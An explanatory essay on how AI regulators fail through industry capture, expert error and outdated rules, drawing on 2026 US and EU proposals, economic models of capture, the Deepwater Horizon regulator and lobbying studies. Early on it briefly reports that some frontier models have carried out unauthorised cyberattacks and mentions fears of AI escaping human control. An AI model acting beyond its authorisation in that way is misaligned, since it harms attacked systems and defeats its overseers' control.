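# How regulators of powerful AI can fail through capture, expert error and outdated rules

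## What an AI regulator is and three ways it can fail

An AI regulator is a public or government-licensed body that can set binding conditions on building or releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its work resembles that of the agencies that oversee aircraft, medicines or banks. It sets rules, such as which tests a company must run before releasing a system, and it may require companies to get permission before they go ahead. It inspects companies by reading their records, testing their systems or stationing people in their offices. It punishes violations with fines, orders to withdraw a product or, through the courts, prison. Few regulators hold all of these powers in full. A body that holds none of them, such as an advisory committee, is not a regulator in this sense.

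The current argument is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the latest ones solve long, multistep problems on their own, and that some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

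Developers train such a model by having computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about twelve days if every chip performed 10^15 operations a second without a pause. A company can estimate its training compute before training starts, which is one reason several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

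Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree on when, or whether, anyone will build it. American politics now also uses the word in two much broader senses. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so any chatbot is now "super intelligence" in official American usage. Two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, apply the word in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, "match" might already cover some frontier models on sale. An agency enforcing the ban would have to decide early whether it does, and could decide wrongly.

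### Bodies and proposals in December 2026

The European Commission is already an AI regulator. Under the European Union's AI Act, it supervises the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission does not license models, so a company needs no approval before releasing one.

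The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and the states have acted first. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the main state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to state officials. Illinois will soon require developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee private organisations that verify AI risks.

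The federal executive branch has improvised. Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In the same month the Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which had to cut off access to its latest models temporarily, and the White House reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. During those weeks the Commerce Department acted as an AI regulator under a law that Congress had written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart call reliance on such laws "regulatory debt".

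Executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The Accord has no legal force, though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that its measures may later become law. The one-page document commits each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not establish a common auditor or a common method of testing. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Accord itself carries no penalty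 for missing these deadlines.

The Super Intelligence Force is also not a regulator, at least on the tasks announced so far. Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it coordinates AI policy across the federal government and has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the dangers and benefits of AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's separate task force is meant to coordinate the department's own enforcement work.

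The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest of the proposals for a real regulator. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and review processes. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

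Other members of Congress would give existing departments new powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several such bills. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed prefers an independent AI safety agency.

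In the summer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different design, a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US broker-dealers (firms that trade securities). Such a body would count as an AI regulator only if a government gave it authority. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the comparison leaves out what makes FINRA work. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AI does not yet have equivalent laws or an equivalent agency.

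On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them. Companies would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. A waiting period would apply before a much more capable model could help to build its successor. Regulators could also hold back models whose capabilities had exceeded their safety measures. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed most of this but saw little in it that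 would give the audits force, since the major companies already test their models before release.

None of these federal bills is law. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control in January 2027, plan many AI bills. In early December, however, Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill. Members had not agreed whether federal law should displace state law or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

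### False approval and false refusal

A regulator with the power to stop things can make two kinds of error. A false approval allows something that should have been stopped, such as a model that then helps a criminal break into hospital networks. A false refusal stops or delays something that should have been allowed, such as a model that would have found the weakness in those networks first. A rule that exempts a dangerous model from review also produces a false approval.

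With a given amount of information, a regulator that demands stronger proof of safety will make fewer false approvals but more false refusals. Better information can reduce both errors. False approvals are more visible because the people they harm can be identified and can sue, whereas the people a delayed product would have helped seldom find out.

Much of the dispute in Washington is about how much weight to give each of these errors. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) quotes Trump describing a race with China that has a winner and a loser, so for him the more serious mistake is delay. Sanders fears a system that escapes human control, and a regulator that wrongly approved such a system could not correct the mistake afterwards.

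Knowing that a decision was a false approval or a false refusal does not explain why the regulator made it. Capture, expert error and outdated rules are three causes that recur in the history of regulation. They need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Asking what would have happened otherwise, or when things went wrong, helps to tell them apart.

### Three diagnostic questions

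**Capture.** Regulatory capture means that an interested party's influence turns a regulator's decisions away from the public interest. The interested party may be a company, but officials and their political superiors have interests too. The question is: *would the decision change if the interested party had no influence?*

To establish capture, investigators must show that companies' influence changed a regulator's decision and that the change left the public worse off. The second finding is needed because companies also influence regulators by telling them things that are true. If a developer demonstrates that a proposed test gives meaningless results and the agency drops the test, the developer has changed the decision and the public is better off. If officials would have reached the same decision without lobbying, the decision is not evidence of capture, however hard the company lobbied.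 Nobody can observe what officials would have decided without lobbying, so investigators have to infer it from earlier drafts, from staff advice that the leadership overruled, or from the treatment of companies with less access.

**Technocratic error.** This is a wrong decision by honest officials who trusted a mistaken technical measure, model or forecast. Here the question is: *would the decision change if officials had known what they could have known at the time?*

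The last part of the question separates error from bad luck. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so laws written then risked imposing pointless duties while missing the real hazards. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei runs a company that such laws would have bound, so he has a stake in the case for having waited. But if he is right about what was known, a 2023 law that missed the main danger would have failed without technocratic error, unless its drafters had claimed more certainty than the evidence supported.

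Concealment is a borderline case of capture. Suppose a company hides a bad test result, and honest officials who could not have known better approve the model. This still counts as capture, even though no official acted improperly, because the officials would have made a better decision if the company had not controlled the information.

**Ossification.** A regulator ossifies when it cannot make, revise or repeal rules as fast as their subject changes. The test is whether a rule that is wrong now was right when it was made. If a rule is missing, the test is whether the earlier choice to do without one was right at the time.

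The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in Persuasion, expects technological change to overtake detailed AI statutes almost at once. He also says that when trucking became important in the United States, Congress assigned it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, an agency designed for railways, although the economics of the two industries were very different. The existing rules may have suited railways well, but extending them to trucks was a new decision. If Fukuyama is right, that decision was a mistake from the start, so it is an example of error rather than ossification.

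Fukuyama's essay also shows that a remedy for one failure can lead to another. A legislature can give the regulator wide discretion instead of fixed rules so that it can keep up with the technology, but this gives lobbyists frequent new decisions to try to influence. A government that lacks expertise can hand the work to private bodies to try to avoid technical mistakes, but Fukuyama warns that this could easily lead to capture by large companies.

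### One threshold with all three faults

An invented case shows how these failures can overlap. A new agency plans to review every model that takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train. A company whose next model will take 3 × 10^26 lobbies for a higher threshold, and the agency settles on 10^27. Training compute turns out to be a poor guide to danger, as published research had already suggested. An agency that knew this research would have sorted models by a short test of what they can do. Nobody has revised the threshold since. The table shows what would have happened to each of four models if one thing had been different.

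| Model | What happened | Without the lobbying | If officials had known the published results | If the agency had switched to the test after year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own, dangerous, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, year one | Went on sale without review | Review | Review | No difference |
| A small dangerous model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, year one | Went on sale without review | No difference | Review | No difference |
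| A harmless weather model, 2 × 10^27 FLOP, year one | Waited nine months for review | No difference | Prompt release | No difference |
| A small dangerous model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, year five | Went on sale without review | No difference | Review | Review |

Capture affected only the decision on the company's own model. The lobbying would make the news, and a story about it would be true, but if the legislature responded by restoring the line at 10^26, three of the four mistakes would remain. Technocratic error affected every decision, including the false refusal of the weather model, so in this case the wrong measure did more damage than the lobbying.

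The role of ossification is harder to determine. The threshold was already wrong when the agency adopted it, so slowness cannot explain anything that happened in year one, but it helps explain what happened by year five. The last model got through because the agency chose a bad threshold and then left it unchanged for years. Correcting either fault would have been enough to stop that model.

Whether capture also explains the agency's failure to revise the rule is a separate question. If the agency had drafted a revision and the company had talked it out of publishing it, the company's influence would account for the year-five release as well. If the agency lacked the staff to revise the rule, or had to wait for an act of Congress, the fault is ossification, and stricter lobbying rules would not have helped.

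## Capture by the companies being regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist Stigler (1971) argued that industries often want regulation and obtain it for themselves, contrary to the common 1960s view that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail. The state can prohibit, compel, give money and take it, so every industry has a reason to try to influence it. ProMarket (2022) traces the argument to an earlier study, in which Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating electricity companies had lowered prices for their customers, which suggested that regulation might be benefiting someone else.

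Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although the article has become the standard reference for the idea. His explanation depends on which groups have a reason to take part in the regulatory process, and it does not require officials to be corrupt.

### Why five companies can outweigh a country

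Suppose a rule would bring each of five companies $100 million and cost each of 330 million people $3. The public would lose $990 million, about twice the companies' combined gain of $500 million. If a campaign for the rule cost $20 million, one company could pay for all of it and still come out $80 million ahead.

For most of the 330 million, an hour spent reading about the rule and writing to a senator is worth more than $3, and one letter is unlikely to change anything, so it makes sense for them not to learn about the rule. A consumer group could fight it on everyone's behalf, but people would save their $3 whether or not they had paid the group's dues, so the group would struggle to raise money. The public would easily win a referendum on the rule, but governments do not hold referendums on single rules. The officials who write the rule will therefore hear mainly from the five companies.

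Stigler illustrated the argument with how American states regulated trucking and licensed occupations. He expected that any industry with enough political power would use it to keep out new competitors.

The public sometimes wins against a few companies, even when each company has far more at stake than any one person. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, imposed heavy costs on a handful of carmakers to benefit the whole population. Large groups do win when an issue is prominent enough for politicians to build careers on it. AI is already prominent, but voters who want it regulated seldom have a view on how a law should define an open-source model or who should pay for an audit. On such questions, the companies may well be the only ones to submit comments.

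### What an agency can hide

Stigler explained why companies try to influence an agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models what an agency can sell to a company and what it would cost to prevent the sale. The model has a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature pays the firm for a service without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low, which the firm itself knows. The agency inspects the firm and sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing. Since some inspections do find nothing, the legislature cannot tell whether the agency is hiding proof.

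In a hypothetical case, a low-cost firm can provide the service for $80 million and a high-cost firm for $100 million. A legislature that must have the service but doesn't know which kind of firm it is dealing with has to offer $100 million, so a low-cost firm makes $20 million in extra profit. If the agency gives the legislature proof that the firm's costs are low, the legislature will pay only $80 million and the firm loses that extra profit. The firm would therefore pay up to $20 million to keep the agency quiet.

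It cannot simply hand over the money, because bribery is a crime. It has to use roundabout favours, such as a well-paid job in a few years' time, and these cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. Suppose every dollar of benefit to officials costs the firm two dollars. The firm's $20 million then buys favours that officials value at $10 million. If the legislature pays the agency at least $10 million for producing the proof, the firm cannot outbid it. In symbols, the reward *s* has to satisfy

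*s* ≥ *R* / (1 + *λ*)

where *R* is the firm's profit from secrecy and *λ* is the extra cost to the firm of giving officials one dollar's worth of benefit. Here *R* is $20 million and *λ* is 1.

The legislature can also make the secret less valuable. If it reimburses 60% of the firm's measured costs and adds a fixed sum, a low-cost firm gains only 40% of the $20 million difference by pretending to be a high-cost one. *R* falls to $8 million and the necessary reward to $4 million. But the firm keeps only 40 cents of every dollar it saves, so it has less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a legislature worried about capture will accept this loss of efficiency to reduce what interest groups have at stake.

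An AI regulator would hold similar secrets. If its inspectors found that a model had failed a safety test, they could report the failure or file the test as inconclusive. If a delay would cost the company $1 billion, and it still had to spend two dollars to give officials one dollar's worth of favours, it could offer them up to $500 million worth for their silence. No legislature will pay its inspectors that much. The legislature could instead raise *λ*, making favours more expensive to provide, for example by banning inspectors from working for the companies afterwards. It could also give a second team access to the same results, because a company gains little by silencing one team if the other may report.

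The model assumes that officials respond only to rewards, but many inspectors would report a dangerous AI system without a reward. In practice, it helps identify the posts where officials have the most to lose by being honest.

### The revolving door

The future job in the example is the most familiar kind of favour. People call the movement of staff between government and industry the revolving door. The term also covers agencies hiring from the companies they regulate.

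Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) collected several AI cases in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

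Neither case proves that anyone changed a decision in return for a job. Cédric O had left office by the time he lobbied for Mistral, so he was selling his contacts and his knowledge of government. To show that an official had traded a decision for a job, an investigator would look for leniency before the move, especially towards the future employer. Interviewees in the same study disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. One predicted that once AI rules were in force, it could reach the scale of the defence industry's, because how a single line was interpreted could decide whether a company survived.

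The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Under a flat ban on moves between industry and government, an agency could not hire them and would make more technical mistakes. A waiting period before officials can take industry jobs, together with better government pay, loses less expertise, though the waiting period still stops some able people from applying.

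### Raising barriers and weakening rules

The industries Stigler described wanted strict rules because those rules kept competitors out. If every AI developer had to buy a $10 million audit, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one. A large company may consider the audit worth the price even if it does nothing for safety.

Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules, remove them or keep them from being enforced. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. It causes false approvals, whereas barrier-raising causes false refusals because the rule holds back harmless products from smaller companies. The two problems also need different remedies. Cheaper compliance helps small companies past a barrier, but it does not fix a rule that is too weak.

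People who warn of regulatory capture in AI usually mean rules that create barriers to entry. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed effects on competition. One of the three thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, since the price alone keeps newcomers out. That is a good argument about rules that bind only frontier developers, but it fails if a law imposes the same duties on companies training much smaller models.

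Another argument, made in early 2024, was that AI companies had no interest in regulatory barriers yet because they had not managed to commercialise their products. They now have large businesses to protect, so their motive to seek such barriers is stronger.

A large developer might persuade a legislature to require a long list of documents that the developer already produces and to leave out the one test that its own model would fail. The same law would then both create a barrier for small competitors and let the most dangerous model escape review.

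### A standard of proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss say that anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. The person making the claim must also provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

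Carpenter also warns that a rule matching one group's wishes is not enough to establish capture, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes.

The public interest is hard to define for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, the answers contained 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some interviewees also named innovation, competitiveness, privacy or community empowerment. The same statute may therefore look captured both to someone who puts innovation first and finds it too strict, and to someone who puts safety first and finds it too lax. If investigators name the goal in advance, readers can at least see which value judgement their finding depends on.

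### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the following months. The Minerals Management Service was the federal agency responsible for offshore drilling. Third Bit's short blog essay *Regulatory Capture* calls the agency a textbook example of capture, as do many other commentators.

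Congress had already set a benchmark for the public interest by requiring companies to get permits that assessed the threat to endangered species before they drilled. The agency let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf without these permits. It also gave companies a blanket exemption from writing environmental impact statements.

There is good evidence that the agency fell short of this benchmark, to the industry's advantage. In 2009 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another federal agency, accused the Service of understating the likelihood and consequences of a major spill. Staff scientists said that when they found a high risk of an accident, managers overruled or altered their reports. After the explosion the interior secretary said he would delay new drilling permits, but the Service issued at least five more within three weeks.

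Intent and cause are harder to establish. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in May 2010 that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. These findings are strong evidence of capture in that office, but different officials exempted BP from the environmental review, so the gifts do not explain the exemption.

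Christopher Carrigan, in his chapter on the Service in Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that its behaviour reflected political demands more than the industry's influence. The Service also collected the government's oil royalties, and Congress and several presidents wanted more drilling. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict before the Fukushima accident, because it was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. If Carrigan is right, removing BP's influence might have left the exemption in place. Some of the Service's managers may also have honestly believed that a deepwater blowout was very unlikely, which would make part of the failure a technical error.

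The case therefore meets the standard for some of the inspections but not for the exemptions. It is even weaker for the spill itself, because someone would also have to show that a proper environmental review would have changed how BP drilled the well.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. The Obama administration abolished the Minerals Management Service and put safety, leasing and revenue into separate bodies. That deals with the conflict between collecting royalties and enforcing safety, but it would not by itself stop an inspector from accepting a company's gifts.

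### Lobbying and campaign money

Most people who lobby on AI work for companies, as Stigler's arithmetic suggests they would. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the AI industry.

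*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. It also describes pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly AI policy from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. The money goes to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not give to candidates.

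The companies fund different sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. Some of the companies' spending may therefore cancel out, which makes it harder to say that "the industry" is capturing Congress. But the public could still be harmed, because companies that disagree about whether to have a law can still oppose the same provisions if those would cost them money.

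These figures measure effort, and a company may spend heavily either because it is winning or because it expects to lose. The lobbying counts also miss some important contacts. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about salon dinners, private meetings and informational panels, and one said that elected officials feel obliged to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

### What three studies of AI policy measured

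Researchers have tried to go beyond spending by asking insiders, reading the news and counting what companies send to agencies.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. The final version of the list has 15 entries.

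Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, more than anything else. One example was the claim that any regulation would hand China victory in an arms race. Another was the publication of voluntary safety policies, which legislators may then treat as the starting point for a law. Another interviewee described how companies move the argument into technical detail, where their staff know more than anyone else present. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9.

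These counts show what a small group of well-placed people had noticed, and the list they were shown may have prompted some of their answers. Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, a finding that people who cite the study as evidence of capture tend to leave out. The interviewees saw a great deal of company influence, but in early 2024 there was very little policy for it to distort.

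Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most frequent included companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them in a self-serving way.

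The two readers' separate labels matched completely on only 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common on 35. The readers then discussed the articles and agreed on a set of labels, but because they disagreed so much at the start, a different pair might have agreed on a different set.

The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum and 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The two collections would therefore give different estimates of how common these practices are.

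The list also includes conduct that is far from capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, such as "hyping technologies" and sponsoring a conference. A company can exaggerate what its product does without changing any official's decision, and Birhane and colleagues say they have not measured whether any of this conduct affected regulation. Their catalogue is most useful as a list of conduct to investigate for signs of capture. The older literature neglects some of it, such as companies breaking a law for so long that breaking it becomes normal.

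US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. One worry is that companies will bury officials in technical material that nobody else has the resources to check. Legal scholars call this information capture. If this were happening through public comments, business comments should contain an unusual amount of evidence. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues counted what companies send to agencies.

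The researchers collected 40 dockets, the public files in which agencies gather comments, from 10 federal agencies. After they removed very short comments and mass mailings, 2,664 comments were left. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited, and checked samples by hand.

Business comments cited less evidence than those from any other group except private individuals. Among comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

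This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments. So do Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload as a problem in AI policy. But companies can get their way without citing anything. A business that had already made its case in a private meeting would have little reason to cite many sources in its public comment. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate that businesses did, so companies may leave the legal citations to them.

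Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on other subjects has had mixed results. Some studies have found that business comments influence final rules more than other comments do. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

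In the dockets, 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of these were businesses, 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities. This concentration deserves more attention from regulators than the averages do. An agency worried about relying on too few sources should look at these organisations one by one, whatever their sector.

Capture through dependence on company expertise may be harder to see. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, most of whom work for the dominant technology companies. The paper treats this as a reason not to regulate AI in haste, but it could equally be a reason to hire engineers before writing the rules. Officials who wait without gaining their own expertise will be just as dependent on the companies when they do act.

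### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts finished drafting the code in July 2025, with input from companies, civil society groups and academics.

Birhane and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, say that the code became weaker with each draft until its protections for human rights were optional. They also cite documents about wider EU regulation of AI, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. These describe years of direct pressure and the use of experts funded by technology companies. The Observatory concludes that companies reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main products.

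If the public interest means protecting human rights, the drafts moved away from it, and companies lobbied for weaker duties. It is less certain whether the lobbying caused the change. The drafters may have decided that the Act did not allow them to make those duties compulsory. Or the Commission may have wanted a text that companies would sign, since a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. That would give companies considerable power without threats or favours, although Meta refused to sign even the final version.

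The best evidence would come from comparing each draft with the comments submitted before it. The case for capture would be much stronger if drafters removed a duty that only companies had objected to, and either gave no reason or repeated the companies' reason in the companies' words, but weaker if lawyers with no stake had raised the same objection. Notes of private meetings would also help, because a company may ask for more in private than in a comment that its critics will read.

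### When a company asks for a rule

People can also be too suspicious of companies. When an AI company supports a safety law, critics often conclude from that support alone that the law must be a case of capture, meant to shut out competitors.

How much the company's support for a rule reveals depends on which other rules it would support. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposed rules would help the company at the public's expense, the other 70 would serve the public, and the company backs 27 of the 30 harmful ones. If it also backs 42 of the 70 good rules, perhaps because clear rules make its business easier to plan, then 39% of the rules it supports are harmful. That is close to the 30% of all proposals that are harmful, so its support is only weak evidence against a rule. If it backs only seven of the good rules, 79% of the rules it supports are harmful, and critics have good reason to be suspicious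 of its support. The company's record on other rules is therefore worth examining before anyone draws a conclusion from its support for this one.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies ask for regulation because they believe public safety should come first, some because they want to embarrass a competitor, and some because they expect a law anyway and want it to be workable. One former congressional staffer described companies that want to turn their existing practices into law, which would require no extra spending from them but would force their competitors to catch up.

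People who allege capture can also have interests at stake. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these claims, particularly those from businesses that would gain from having no rules. An investor in small AI companies has a financial reason to call a licensing law a plot by large ones. The law may still be bad, but the investor's word is no better evidence than the large company's.

Some kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere support from self-serving support:

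- **What the rule costs the company.** Support means more if the company would have to change its plans, and if the rule would hurt it more than its competitors.
- **What it asks for in private.** Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive behind closed doors.
- **What it wants to exempt.** A company that supports a law in general and asks for an exception that fits its own product has shown which of the two matters more to it.
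- **Whether its position survives a change of fortune.** A company that wanted a pause while it was behind, and still wants one after it has taken the lead, is more believable than one that changed its mind on the way.

Amodei's November proposals for Anthropic's industry include compulsory safety testing before release and a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successor. Anthropic already does this testing, so the requirement would burden it little, and its support fits the staffer's account of companies that want their own practices made law. The waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company was ahead. If that were Anthropic, its support would go against its commercial interest and would therefore be good evidence of sincerity. If Anthropic were behind, the waiting period would slow down its competitors. Evidence about its private lobbying on the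 details would be more informative than the essay.

Knowing why a company supports a rule would not settle whether the rule is good. A selfish company can support a law that protects the public, as a maker of fire doors might support a fire code. A company whose engineers sincerely believe in a test can persuade a regulator to adopt it even if it does not work. The same problem arises with outside experts who work closely with the companies, and it is part of the dispute over the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A regulator that wants to know whether a test works will have to get someone other than its supporters to try it.

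## Private auditors and evaluators placed inside AI companies

A government that lacks engineers can let private firms test AI systems and limit its own role to checking those firms. Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out a full version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets*, having first published it in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, which the scheme could regulate.

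### Regulators that compete for customers

In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that result, and it requires each company to choose one and pay for its services. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations, while the government audits the private regulator. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between the regulators to lead to investment in new testing methods, which they think the public sector is unlikely to develop.

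Regulatory markets are meant to solve two problems. Legislatures are slow to turn a broad duty into technical requirements, and when they leave that job to industry standards bodies, companies end up making choices about values that voters should make. In a regulatory market, elected governments would set the goals and private regulators would work out how to meet them.

The government can audit a private regulator's results only if it can measure them. It can count car accidents, but the worst outcomes from frontier AI would be rare. Suppose a careful regulator leaves a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one leaves a 3% chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one 86%. The government would probably see two clean records and could not tell from them which regulator deserved its licence.

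*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) for what customers do with its models. For example, if a criminal used a model to commit fraud, the victim generally could not recover the loss from the developer. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law could still go ahead. The private bodies would oversee whole companies rather than single models, partly because developers now update their models almost every week.

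The value of this protection to a developer depends on how much it expects to lose in court. A developer that expects $50 million in misuse claims would spend $10 million on certification, while one that expects $5 million would not. The scheme would therefore attract the developers with the most to lose in court, which is useful if the certifiers are strict. If they are lax, the public gives up its lawsuits and gets little oversight in exchange. It also loses an independent check, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that its certifier never asked for. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and the scheme's success would depend heavily on them.

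### Three state laws and one old problem

State legislatures have started to give private auditors a role in AI regulation. Under one California law, SB 813, the state designates private verifiers, and another, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire auditors.

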